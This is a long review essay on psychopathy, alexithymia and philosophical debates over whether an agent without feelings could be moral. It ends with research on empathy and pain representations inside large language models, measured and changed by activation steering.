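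Gawronski and Ng stress that the three values describe patterns in people's answers, not what happens in their minds. A low N could mean that someone does not know the norm, knows it but rejects it, or accepts it but does not think of it when reading the dilemma.

### Do they know right from wrong but not care?

Cima's conclusion that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care is often repeated. They do know a good deal about right and wrong. In Aharoni's study, prisoners with high psychopathy scores could tell moral rules from conventional ones about as well as those with low scores. High scorers in Cardinale and Marsh's study agreed that throwing a rock at a stranger is worse if it hits than if it misses. People evidently don't need a strong response to victims to learn which acts others condemn.

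Researchers disagree about whether this knowledge is complete. Gawronski and Ng describe an experiment that tested this by asking some participants whether they personally found each act acceptable and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy know what society thinks but don't care, they should differ from others only in their personal views.

This was true only of the preference for inaction. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms, both in their own views and in their estimates of society's views. For consequences, the difference came mainly from their estimates of society's views. So they seem both to have different moral standards and to know somewhat less about other people's. But people often assume that others agree with them, so those with more psychopathic traits may have misjudged society's standards because their own were different.

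Brain scans have not resolved the dispute. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (Lenzen, Donges and colleagues, 2021) combined 45 analyses of scans taken during tasks involving morality, empathy or understanding other minds. Psychopathy was associated with lower activity in some regions, including the amygdala, and higher activity in others, including the insula. Lenzen and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say they can't tell whether the differences cause psychopathic behaviour or result from it. Even a reliable difference would not show whether someone lacked moral knowledge or had it but failed to act on it.

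"Don't care" is also too strong a description of most people in these experiments. Many were students or online volunteers who scored somewhat higher than average on a psychopathy questionnaire, and they cared less than other people about some things. The results fit the more modest claim that people high in psychopathy know most common moral rules but give less weight to the harm or fear that makes breaking them wrong.

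How any of this affects what people do is less clear. When Tassy's students said they would divert the fumes, they were answering a question about an imaginary hospital. Cardinale and Marsh found that people who thought it more acceptable to frighten others also reported more planned aggression, such as bullying, but this finding also relied on self-reports.

People's stated values don't even reliably predict their answers to dilemmas. In the studies that Gawronski and Ng combined, people who claimed to care equally about everyone's welfare were no more sensitive to consequences than anyone else. Normal answers are also poor evidence that someone will behave normally. Many of the offenders Cima studied were in custody for murder or sexual offences, yet they answered the dilemmas much as men in the general population did.

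A better test would require people to give something up. Researchers could ask people high in psychopathy whether it would be wrong to let a stranger suffer electric shocks, and let them choose between resting and squeezing a handgrip to prevent some of the shocks, as in the placebo experiment. If they said it was wrong as often as other people did, but rested more, that would be much more direct evidence that they know what is right but don't care.

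## Alexithymia: feelings that cannot be identified

People high in psychopathy seem to give others' suffering little weight, perhaps because they feel little about it. People with alexithymia may instead have feelings about another person's suffering but not recognise what those feelings are.

The word *alexithymia* comes from Greek and means roughly "no words for feelings". The trait varies by degree, and about one person in ten has a high level of it. Such a person may know that she is upset but not whether she is angry, sad or frightened. The Max Planck Society's *Psychopaths* (2024), a research summary for the public, explains that people with alexithymia tend to perceive their feelings as purely physical sensations. A woman whose brother is in hospital, for example, might notice a tight chest and an upset stomach and think she has eaten something bad.

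If her worry is real, her case can help show whether concern for others depends on having access to one's own feelings or just on having them. Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, define the trait more broadly, to include a reduced capacity to experience emotions. But the questionnaire that they and most other researchers use doesn't measure how much people feel.

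### Measuring what people cannot describe

That questionnaire is the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale, or TAS-20. People rate each statement about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals range from 20 to 100. Seven statements concern identifying feelings, and five concern describing them, such as "It is difficult for me to find the right words for my feelings". The other eight measure whether a person tends to think about outside events instead of feelings. A total of 61 or more counts as alexithymia, and 51 or less as its absence.

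The original version of the TAS-20 also had statements about daydreaming, because clinicians had noticed that patients with alexithymia had little imagination. According to *Alexithymia and eating disorders*, the developers dropped these statements because they correlated poorly with the rest of the scale. High scorers may therefore differ in how well they can imagine another person's suffering, and the TAS-20 would not detect this difference.

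A more basic problem is that the scale relies on self-knowledge that people with alexithymia supposedly lack. People can agree that they have trouble identifying their feelings only if they have noticed the trouble, and someone who has never been able to tell fear from anger may not realise that other people can.

In *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024) gave the TAS-20 to 315 people from the general population and 50 patients in a German forensic hospital, which treats offenders with mental disorders. The average scores were almost the same, at 46.4 for the general population and 47.2 for the patients, although earlier research had found more alexithymia in such patients. Burghart and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been unaware of their own difficulties, though treatment may also have reduced them. One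 way to check is to have other people rate the participants too, as in *Alexithymia and Impaired Mentalization*.

The TAS-20 may also pick up general unhappiness, since anxious or depressed people often find their feelings confusing. *Discriminant Validity of the 20-Item Toronto Alexithymia Scale* describes a revived dispute about whether the scale can distinguish alexithymia from psychological distress. *Predictive Discriminant Validity of the 20-Item Toronto Alexithymia Scale* defends the scale, pointing out that people's scores may rise when they are distressed but their ranking stays fairly stable. This suggests that the scale measures a lasting trait, but it is weaker evidence that the trait is alexithymia, because some people also stay more distressed than others for years.

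Some evidence suggests that people with high alexithymia scores have feelings they can't identify. In Patil and Silani's survey, higher scorers reported more personal distress in response to others' emotions. In Burghart's general-population sample, trouble identifying feelings correlated with personal distress at 0.55. Part of this link may be circular if the TAS-20 itself measures distress, but the link is hard to reconcile with the idea that high scorers feel nothing.

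### Watching someone close get a shock

In *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia* (2010), Bird, Silani and colleagues tested whether alexithymia affects how the brain responds to another person's pain. They also wanted to separate its effects from those of autism, a developmental condition marked by social difficulties and by repetitive behaviour or narrow interests. Researchers have often described autistic people as lacking empathy, but any such lack might come from alexithymia, which about half of autistic people have in severe form.

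The researchers chose 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic men with similar alexithymia scores, ages and IQs. The set-up followed Singer's 2004 experiment with couples, except that the companion receiving the shocks could also be a relative or friend. Before each shock, an arrow on a screen showed whether it would be painful. The men could see their companion's hand but not the face, so trouble reading faces could not affect the results.

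Men with higher alexithymia scores tended to show a weaker response in the left anterior insula to their companion's pain. The correlation was −0.51 among the autistic men and −0.54 among the others. Once the researchers accounted for alexithymia, the two groups' responses did not differ. With 18 men in each group, these correlations are imprecise, and the true value among autistic men could plausibly lie between −0.05 and −0.79. But finding nearly the same relationship in both groups makes it more credible.

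The men also rated how unpleasant they found each shock to their companion, and these ratings did not vary with alexithymia. Bird and colleagues speculate that men with more alexithymia answered by following a rule, perhaps about what they were expected to say. The task made this easy, because a dark arrow always meant pain. These men may instead have been just as bothered as the others, and their weaker insula response may reflect something else, such as paying less attention to their own bodies.

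Later research has not settled whether alexithymia or autism matters more for empathy. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* describes one study in which alexithymia contributed to differences in empathic concern beyond those explained by an autism diagnosis, and another in which the diagnosis predicted empathy better than alexithymia did. If Bird and colleagues are right, many autistic people share others' feelings normally, which complicates the philosopher Jeanette Kennett's use of autism as an example of moral agency without empathy.

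### Footbridges and hurtful remarks

Patil and Silani tested whether alexithymia also affects moral judgement. In an online survey, 331 Italian speakers, mostly young adults, rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it would be to push the man in the footbridge dilemma. They also rated diverting the fumes in a version of the hospital dilemma with five patients in danger instead of 53. The average rating was 2.5 for pushing the man and 4.6 for diverting the fumes.

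People with more alexithymia gave more "utilitarian" answers about the footbridge. Each extra point on the TAS-20 raised the odds of a higher rating by 2.5%, so a ten-point difference would raise them by about 28%. For the fumes, the increase per point was 1.7%, which narrowly missed significance. Patil and Silani had predicted an effect only for the footbridge, because pushing someone to his death is more upsetting than flipping a switch. But the two results are too close to conclude that alexithymia matters in one case and not the other.

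Patil and Silani attribute the footbridge result to lower empathic concern. People with more alexithymia reported less concern, and people who reported less concern found pushing more appropriate. Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013) found strong support for the second link in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, a survey of 1,339 people. Those who would push the man averaged 20.5 for empathic concern, against 24.4 for those who would not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in personal distress or perspective-taking. Research with the CNI model suggests that such willingness to push probably reflects weaker regard for the norm against killing, not greater care for the five.

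However, lower concern explains very little of alexithymia's effect. Patil and Silani's figures imply that with an alexithymia score one standard deviation higher, the resulting drop in concern would raise the footbridge rating by only about 0.03 points.

It is also unclear whether people with alexithymia really have less concern. The questionnaire measures concern through people's reports of their feelings, such as whether they feel protective when they see somebody being taken advantage of. A person who can't identify feelings might feel protective and not know it. The footbridge ratings are more informative here because participants could give them without naming any feeling.

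Researchers tried to separate the effects of alexithymia and autism on moral judgement in two small studies. In *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments* (Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, 2015), 25 autistic and 22 non-autistic people rated how acceptable it would be to say each of 100 statements to someone, including "I bought you a present" and "I could easily hurt you". The groups had similar alexithymia scores, and their average judgements did not differ significantly.

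Among the non-autistic participants, alexithymia correlated at 0.72 with unusual judgements. Those with more alexithymia thought it more acceptable to frighten, sadden, anger or disgust people, and less acceptable to make them happy. A correlation this strong from only 22 people is probably an overestimate. Among the autistic participants, the correlation was −0.05. Their alexithymia scores varied less, which tends to weaken a correlation, but that alone would have lowered it only from 0.72 to about 0.55.

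Brewer and colleagues also asked participants which emotion each remark would make them feel. Non-autistic people who gave unusual answers also tended to make unusual moral judgements, but autistic people who gave unusual answers did not. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants may have based their judgements on social rules they had learned rather than on identifying their own emotions.

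Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) found a different pattern in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*. They gave sacrificial dilemmas to 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic people, and the two groups were about equally willing to harm someone directly to save more lives. But among the autistic participants, willingness to do the harm increased with alexithymic traits and decreased with autistic traits. They think autistic traits make such situations more distressing, which puts people off the harmful act. The two opposing tendencies could cancel out in the autistic group's average.

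Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their main statistical model is unstable with such a small sample. Even the simpler model they used as a check had at least five predictors for 15 people. If both studies are right, alexithymia affects autistic people's answers to dilemmas but not their judgements of hurtful remarks. This might be because people can judge the remarks by a familiar rule against threatening others, whereas in a dilemma the rules conflict and they have to decide some other way.

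### Does alexithymia explain the lack of empathy in psychopathy?

The shared-representation hypothesis holds that people understand others' pain partly through their own. If they understand others' emotions the same way, people high in psychopathy might lack empathy partly because they can't interpret their own feelings.

*No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) combined 72 articles covering 15,016 people. Psychopathy correlated at 0.21 with alexithymia and −0.31 with empathy, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in alexithymia and 10% in empathy. Results varied widely between studies. Participants rated their own empathy and alexithymia, and overlap between the psychopathy and empathy questionnaires may again have inflated the correlation with empathy.

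One questionnaire distinguishes primary psychopathy, which is callous and low in anxiety, from secondary psychopathy, which is antisocial and anxious. Burghart and Mier found these correlations:

| | Alexithymia | Empathic concern |
|---|---|---|
| Primary psychopathy | 0.28 | −0.49 |
| Secondary psychopathy | 0.43 | −0.23 |

Secondary psychopathy has a stronger link with alexithymia than primary psychopathy does, but primary psychopathy has the stronger link with low concern. Callous people therefore seem to lack concern mostly for some reason other than alexithymia.

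In the few studies that used a version of the Psychopathy Checklist, the callous and manipulative traits of Factor 1 were almost uncorrelated with alexithymia (−0.01). They were also almost uncorrelated with self-reported empathic concern (−0.02), even though Factor 1 includes lack of empathy. These estimates are imprecise, but the second is another reason to distrust what offenders say about their feelings.

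Burghart and colleagues (2024) tested whether alexithymia mediates, or partly accounts for, the link between psychopathy and low empathy. They estimated this indirect effect by multiplying two slopes. In the general-population sample, each extra point on the psychopathy questionnaire went with 0.258 more points of alexithymia. Among people with the same psychopathy score, each extra point of alexithymia went with 0.133 fewer points of empathy. The product, −0.034, is about a quarter of the total link of −0.138. In standard deviations, the indirect effect is −0.073, which Burghart and colleagues call small. It was larger among the forensic patients, at −0.156, but there were only 50 of them.

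Burghart and colleagues conclude that psychopathic people's limited understanding of their own feelings contributes to their lack of empathy. The Max Planck Society presented this to the public as a finding. But the study was cross-sectional (the researchers measured everything at about the same time), so it can't show whether the limited understanding came before the lack of empathy.

The causation could also run the other way, from psychopathy through low empathy to alexithymia. People who take little interest in others' feelings may get little practice in naming feelings, including their own. The published correlations imply an indirect effect of 0.067 in this order, almost the same as the 0.073 in the original order. Both estimates come from the same three correlations, so they can't show which order is right. A fourth factor, such as childhood neglect, might also cause all three traits.

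A randomised trial could provide much better evidence. Researchers could teach some offenders to identify their feelings and see whether their concern for others increased more than that of untrained offenders. Burghart and Mier describe a pilot study in which sex offenders' alexithymia scores improved after four sessions, but they found no studies of such training specifically for people with psychopathy.

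### Having a feeling and knowing what it is about

Alexithymia may also affect whether people help. Patil and Silani cite research by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people with alexithymia were less motivated to relieve another person's distress. This could happen even if they felt a good deal. A man who feels sick at the sight of an injured stranger, but doesn't realise he is upset about the stranger, may just want to get away.

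If this is right, an unpleasant feeling about someone's suffering isn't enough for moral concern, because the person must also connect the feeling with the sufferer. But most of the effects are modest, and many people with high alexithymia scores presumably care a great deal about others. They might come to care in another way, as Brewer's autistic participants seem to have judged hurtful remarks without relying on their own emotions. Those participants still had emotions, so their judgements don't show what someone with no emotions would do.

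## Arguments about an agent that has never felt anything

Everyone in these experiments had some feelings to draw on. People who have never felt a burn have felt grief, and offenders high in psychopathy respond strongly when they imagine their own pain. Philosophers have also asked about an agent with no feelings at all, such as a robot that has never felt pain or pleasure. They have no agreed example to study, so they argue from principles and imagined cases. Some think such an agent could not know why suffering is bad. Others think it would have no motive to relieve suffering, or could not act for moral reasons.

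### What a first pain might teach

The argument from knowledge borrows from a story about Mary, a scientist who grows up in a black-and-white room and learns every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson (1986) argues in *What Mary Didn't Know* that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she will realise how impoverished her idea of other people's mental lives had been.

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains normative knowledge, meaning knowledge about what is good or bad or what people have reason to do. Kahane uses the case against internalism, the theory that people's reasons depend on what already motivates them. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, says more concretely that people learn from a first pain why pain is bad and why we should not inflict it on others. In one of Mørch's versions,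 Mary has congenital insensitivity to pain but knows all about the physiology of pain. She finds a cure for her condition, takes it and burns her hand.

For an agent without feelings, the argument would go like this:

1. Someone who feels pain for the first time learns why pain is bad.
2. So they did not know this before.
3. An agent that has never felt anything is in the position they were in then.
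4. So the agent does not know why pain is bad.

Studying people with congenital insensitivity to pain can't settle whether the argument works, because they have had other bad experiences and the robot would have had none. Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, says people can know from how pain, nausea and heartbreak feel that these experiences are bad. A patient who has mourned her brother may already know what makes suffering bad, even if she doesn't know how a burn feels.

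Lee defends something close to the first premise. Anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like can know that it is bad, but a purely functional concept of pain would arguably not be enough. Someone with such a concept might know only that injury causes a state that makes creatures pull away. Smoke also puts a smoke alarm into a state that makes it sound, and nobody concludes that this state is bad for the alarm.

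Mørch describes an alternative view, from the philosopher David Lewis, that a new experience gives Mary abilities, not facts. After burning her hand, she can imagine, remember and recognise pain. If Lewis is right, the robot might know every fact about pain and lack only a quick way of imagining it. Lacking that ability could still matter. People with congenital insensitivity knew as well as anyone that a dentist's drill hurts, but they underestimated the pain of accidents when they had to work it out from a video.

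Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, accepts that the robot would be missing something but denies that the robot needs it. People have a first-person concept of pain, which includes how pain feels, and a third-person concept, which they use to think about pain in others. An agent with only the third-person concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for the agent to know its obligations and meet them.

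People often make moral judgments about experiences they haven't had. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand that being one matters morally. Having been sad doesn't tell you what depression is like, and a depressed friend might reasonably resent the suggestion that it does. Semler also cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, not exactly what the hurt feels like.

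This is a good answer if the agent can take other people's word that pain is bad. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone prescribes strong painkillers because patients have described the agony. She can do this even if she doesn't know what makes the agony so bad. So Lee and Semler could both be right, Lee that feeling is the original source of this knowledge and Semler that an agent can act on it second-hand.

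It's harder to learn second-hand how much something hurts, but people's choices would help. If a man would rather have a headache for three hours than a toothache for one, an agent that has felt neither can infer that an hour of toothache is at least three times as bad for him as an hour of headache, assuming each hour of headache is equally bad. But babies and animals can't make such choices clearly or describe their pain. Semler points out that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. However, we may understand this by extending what we know from our own pain, while the agent would have to extend what it knows from descriptions of other people's.

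### Is indifference a kind of ignorance?

In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq argues that an agent could not know pain by acquaintance and remain unmoved. Knowledge by acquaintance is Bertrand Russell's term for knowing a thing by being directly aware of it, as you know your own headache, instead of by believing truths about it. Other knowledge of pain, even if perfect, might leave an agent unmoved.

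Atiq's argument has two main premises. The first is that suffering consists of a pain and a felt aversion to that pain. The second is that anyone directly aware of both would also be averse to the pain. It follows that a person who is completely indifferent to someone's suffering is not directly aware of it. Atiq defends the odd-sounding second premise by pointing out that nothing in how a headache feels identifies whose it is. If two people could share one headache, both would want it to stop. A pair of conjoined twins with connected brains, who both cry when one of them gets hurt, may be close to a real example.

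One objection is that kind people aren't acquainted with other people's pain either. Atiq accepts this, but says that empathy gives us an approximation. An empathic person might still look away, so he adds that people who stay and help show a kind of intellectual courage. An agent with no feelings could not have even the approximation that empathy gives.

An agent that has never felt anything might still care about suffering. Even if acquaintance with suffering always produces a motive to relieve it, there might be other ways to get that motive. Everyone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand back, but people also pull back when somebody shouts a warning.

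### Psychopathy, autism and the motive to do right

The philosopher Shaun Nichols used psychopathy to argue in 2002 that moral judgement needs emotion. His target was moral rationalism, the view that morality is a matter of reason, so that someone who ignores it is being irrational. In outline, he argued:

1. People with psychopathy can reason about as well as other people.
2. They nevertheless fail to judge harm as other people do.
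3. Their weak emotional response to others' suffering best explains this failure.
4. So normal moral judgement depends on emotion and not on reason alone.

The second premise has not held up well. Nichols relied on Blair's finding that offenders with psychopathy didn't distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, but in Aharoni's much larger experiment, total psychopathy scores did not predict how well prisoners made this distinction. Even if all three premises were true, they would only show how human beings come to judge that harm is wrong, not that every possible agent has to do it the same way.

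In 2002, Jeanette Kennett argued that moral agency doesn't require empathy, even in humans. Her premises were that autistic people lack empathy and that they can still think about what is right and act on it. She argued that reverence for reasons, a concern to do whatever one has good reason to do, can take the place of empathy. Someone with this concern who learns that she has hurt a colleague will want to put it right because she had no good reason to hurt him, whether or not she shares his feelings.

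In 2014 Elisa Aaltola replied that Kennett had treated two kinds of empathy as one. On Aaltola's account, autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy but plenty of affective empathy, while people with psychopathy have the opposite pattern. If autistic people are moral agents and people with psychopathy are not, this difference suggests that moral agency requires affective empathy.

Both arguments simplify the groups they compare. Bird's experiment suggests that autistic people's responses to others' pain depend more on alexithymia than on autism, so Kennett can't assume that autistic people lack empathy, and Aaltola can't assume that they all have plenty. People high in psychopathy do slightly worse than others on tests of cognitive empathy, and their affective empathy is reduced, not absent.

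Aaltola's argument would be risky even if its descriptions of the groups were accurate, because the groups differ in more than empathy. Semler notes that people with psychopathy also have problems governing their own conduct, which may make them respond badly to reasons of every kind. A man who gambles away his rent, for example, is neglecting his own interests as well as other people's. Alternatively, Semler suggests, people with psychopathy may be bad moral agents, who understand that an act is wrong and do it anyway.

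This second answer allows for a moral agent without affective empathy, but that is little reassurance to anyone who would have to depend on one. If people with psychopathy are moral agents who treat others badly because they don't feel for them, then an agent with no feelings might also be a moral agent that treats others badly.

Kennett's example of autistic people doesn't remove this worry, because they have feelings, and may care about doing right partly because of them. Kant, who inspired this line of thought, described respect for the moral law as a feeling, though one that reason itself produces. Nobody has shown that an agent could revere reasons without feeling anything.

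Semler thinks an agent that has never felt anything could at least want to do right. Most philosophers reject the theory that people act only to get pleasure or avoid pain, under which an agent that felt neither would never act. We do some things for others' sake, whatever we expect to feel. An agent without feelings could likewise want other people to be well. Semler suggests it might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying desires about itself.

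Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, takes the opposite view and appeals to David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move us to act morally without passions. But Hume's followers disagree about whether a desire has to be felt. Semler relies on a popular modern version of Hume's theory, in which a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. By this definition, if a robot believes that a blanket will warm a shivering child, any state that combines with this belief to make the robot fetch one is a desire.

 

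This account of desire doesn't determine which desires an agent has. Véliz cites the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent robot might want people to be free of pain, or it might want to win at chess and not care who gets hurt. Semler agrees that something would have to supply the motivation that feelings often give people.

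### Feeling the pull of a reason

Véliz also has an argument that doesn't depend on how an agent behaves:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that feels can value things.
4. So a being that feels nothing is not a moral agent.

A robot might see a woman struggling with her groceries and offer to carry them. A kind neighbour would treat her aching arms as a reason to help. Véliz says they only trigger an instruction in the robot, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like and no desire to relieve them. Its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one counts.

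In the waiting room described earlier, one observer judged both patients' pain correctly but gave it a weight of only 0.1, so he helped neither. A robot whose list gave their pain a weight of 1 would have helped. Véliz would still deny that the robot valued their relief. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent can value something just by giving it weight in a decision, or must also feel that weight.

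Semler thinks a moral agent doesn't have to feel anything, and argues this by going through four capacities that such an agent needs. The first is acting intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich relies on a belief that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. The second is having moral concepts, and Semler thinks the third-person concept of pain is enough for that.

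The third capacity is responding to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He has to notice the likely injury, treat it as a reason against the short way, and be able to change his route because of it. Semler argues that an agent could do this without feeling anything. People sometimes do the right thing despite their feelings, and fear or frustration can make them act worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for this reason that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers.

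The fourth is moral understanding. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes explaining in your own words why something is wrong and applying that explanation to a similar case. For example, someone who understands why it is wrong to lie to a patient about her diagnosis should be able to work out whether it is wrong to hide her test results. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

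But most of Semler's examples involve people, who are conscious even when a particular belief or decision doesn't feel like anything. Véliz claims only that we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not that we must have felt every kind of pain to understand it. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. Semler still thinks the other side must now explain what a small amount of feeling adds.

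That seems fair in a debate about what is possible, but it would not be if a hospital were deciding whether to let an unfeeling system choose which patients get pain relief. The people who wanted to use the system would then have to show that it works.

Véliz suggests that psychopathy supports the view that morality requires feeling, because callous people tend to tolerate more pain, and moral emotions may require some minimum sensitivity to pain and pleasure. Danziger's patients reported normal empathy without feeling physical pain, so sensitivity to physical pain is probably not required. If there is a minimum, other feelings must be able to meet it.

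### What a zombie can show

Both philosophers test their views on zombies, imaginary creatures that work and behave exactly like human beings but have no experiences. A zombie that touches a hot stove screams and snatches its hand away, but it feels no pain.

Semler imagines a zombie that has injured someone. It knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers the victim compensation. Semler sees no clear reason why its lack of felt empathy should stop us from holding it responsible. Véliz imagines a zombie standing on a woman's foot. The woman tells it that this hurts, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is really responding to the woman's reason.

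People's reactions to these stories may show what they mean by "moral agent". But the stories aren't evidence about whether an unfeeling machine would treat anyone well, because a zombie behaves as we do by definition. Similarly, an engineer can't learn whether a paper bridge could be built by imagining one that responds to every load exactly as a steel bridge does.

A nurse's zombie twin would, by definition, have a state that does everything her pain does except hurt. Burns would cause it, and it would make the twin avoid stoves and wince at a patient's burns. The twin would also have something that works the way her empathy does. A machine without feelings might have neither. People with congenital insensitivity lack both the feeling of pain and the signal that normally produces it, so their trouble with the video clips can't show whether people need the feeling or the signal to judge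 accidents.

Nor would every zombie be kind. The zombie twin of a callous man would walk past an injured stranger, just as he does.

Véliz recognises part of this problem and doubts that anyone will ever build a full functional equivalent of a human moral agent. In her view, morality is too complicated to put into rules, so a machine would have to follow proxies for what matters. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, for example, but vaccinations make children cry, and no list of exceptions will cover every new case.

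Semler replies that this is a problem with programming, not with a lack of consciousness, and that an unfeeling agent need not follow a rulebook. That is right, but a machine that learns from examples can also pick up a bad proxy for pain. If most of the people in pain in its examples were crying, it might treat a crying patient before one who is in worse pain but hides it.

Véliz also makes a bolder claim, that only a sentient agent could spot ethical problems and deal with them adequately. If "adequately" refers to behaviour, this is a prediction that an unfeeling machine could refute by behaving well. If it means responding with feeling, no behaviour could refute the claim, but then it isn't a warning about how the machine will behave.

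### Agency, responsibility and good treatment

Much of this debate conflates three questions about an agent that feels nothing: whether it can be a moral agent, whether it can be responsible for what it does, and whether it will treat suffering beings well. The answers can differ. A morphine pump reliably relieves pain but is not an agent of any kind, while a torturer is a moral agent who is responsible for what he does and treats people terribly.

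Semler and Véliz disagree more about whether AI systems could be moral agents than about whether existing ones are. In a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, but that existing ones are not because they lack mental states and so can't act intentionally. Philosophers who think beliefs and desires are just patterns in behaviour may find it harder to accept that AI systems lack mental states as the systems become more capable, though Semler argues that existing systems fall short on that view too.

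The thesis also distinguishes agents that can act wrongly from agents that can be responsible. A young child who hits his sister might illustrate the difference, if hitting her is wrong but he is too young to deserve full blame.

Véliz argues that moral agency matters in practice because it affects whom we hold responsible. Some American for-profit colleges have used algorithms to find customers for expensive, nearly worthless degrees among people in the poorest areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. If we blamed the algorithm, the people who designed and used it might escape blame. We could not punish the algorithm either, since locking up a machine that doesn't value freedom takes nothing away from it.

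These are good reasons to keep blaming the people, but they don't show that a machine could never share the responsibility. Blaming one party doesn't have to excuse another. When an employee cheats a customer on the company's orders, we can blame both the employee and the company. Semler thinks an unfeeling agent could deserve praise or blame, although some of our usual practices, such as giving praise to make someone happy, would make no sense with it. Semler acknowledges that philosophers who think responsibility depends on emotions will disagree.

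An unfeeling agent might be the wrong one to make some decisions, even if it were responsible and behaved well. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that we have reason to leave certain decisions to humans because relationships and responsibility play a part in them. If a doctor advises a family to end a relative's treatment, the family might reasonably want that doctor to be able to feel the loss.

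These arguments do little to establish whether an unfeeling system would treat sufferers well, which is the question that matters most to the sufferers. At most, Semler shows that such a system could have what it needs to act well, and Véliz shows that its good behaviour would not count as moral action. To find out how a particular system will behave, researchers would have to test whether it notices pain that people hide, correctly judges how bad the pain is, and still helps when helping requires sacrifice and nobody has asked.

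## Whether language models represent other people's suffering

Researchers have begun to run such tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it about the writers' own or other people's troubles. A kind reply to a grieving user may therefore show only that such replies are common in that text. Researchers can investigate what produces the reply by recording and changing the numbers inside the model.

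### Reading a direction and pushing along it

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, and revises the list in a series of layers before it predicts the next word. These numbers are its internal activity. To find a direction for pain, researchers give the model sentences about pain and similar sentences without it. They average the activity for each set and subtract one average from the other:

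v = (1/|P|) Σ h(p) − (1/|C|) Σ h(c)

Here h(p) is the activity for a pain sentence, h(c) is the activity for a control sentence, and |P| and |C| are the numbers of sentences in the two sets. Suppose the activity were two numbers instead of thousands. If pain sentences averaged (5, 2) and controls averaged (1, 2), v would be (4, 0). Researchers could score any new text by how far its activity lies along v, so a text with activity (4, 7) would score higher than one with activity (1, 9).

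A high score shows that the model's activity contains information about pain, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means changing the model's activity from h to h + αv while it writes, where α sets the strength. With α at 0.5, the text at (1, 9) would move to (3, 9). If the model then writes or chooses differently, the direction v can affect what it does. But any large push can disturb a model, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of equally large pushes in random directions.

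Directions in a language model's activations are often easier to use for detecting empathy than for steering it. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) found directions in three small models that separated empathic from unempathic text almost perfectly. But *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that steering along such directions shifts automated ratings of a model's empathy only partly at best. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports that steering does work, but that empathy involves more than one direction. These directions track how empathic a reply sounds, which is different from whether the model represents that someone is suffering.

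### A direction for pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that tracks pain itself. They wrote 200 sentences, half of them about five kinds of pain: physical pain, psychological pain such as grief, social pain such as humiliation, the moral pain of being forced to act against one's values, and the cognitive pain of confusion or repeated failure. The other half were controls that shared something with pain, and described fear, anger or disgust; bad events; harmless bodily sensations such as sunlight on the skin; and neutral facts.

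The team found a pain direction in all 25 models they examined. These were open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and they ranged from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). In every model, a randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen control at least 93% of the time. Sentences about injuries that explicitly did not hurt scored well below the pain sentences but above the other controls, so the direction tracks mostly pain and, to a small extent, injury.

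Sentences about somebody else's pain scored much lower than sentences about "my" pain (−0.07 against +0.84 on average), though they still stood out clearly from the controls. To investigate this difference, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations. In 220 of them the user mistreated the model, for instance by insulting it, rejecting its work or threatening to shut it down. In 100 the user was suffering, and the other 100 were neutral. The researchers measured the activity just before the model's reply. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the average conversation for that model and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

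| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | User's suffering | Neutral talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

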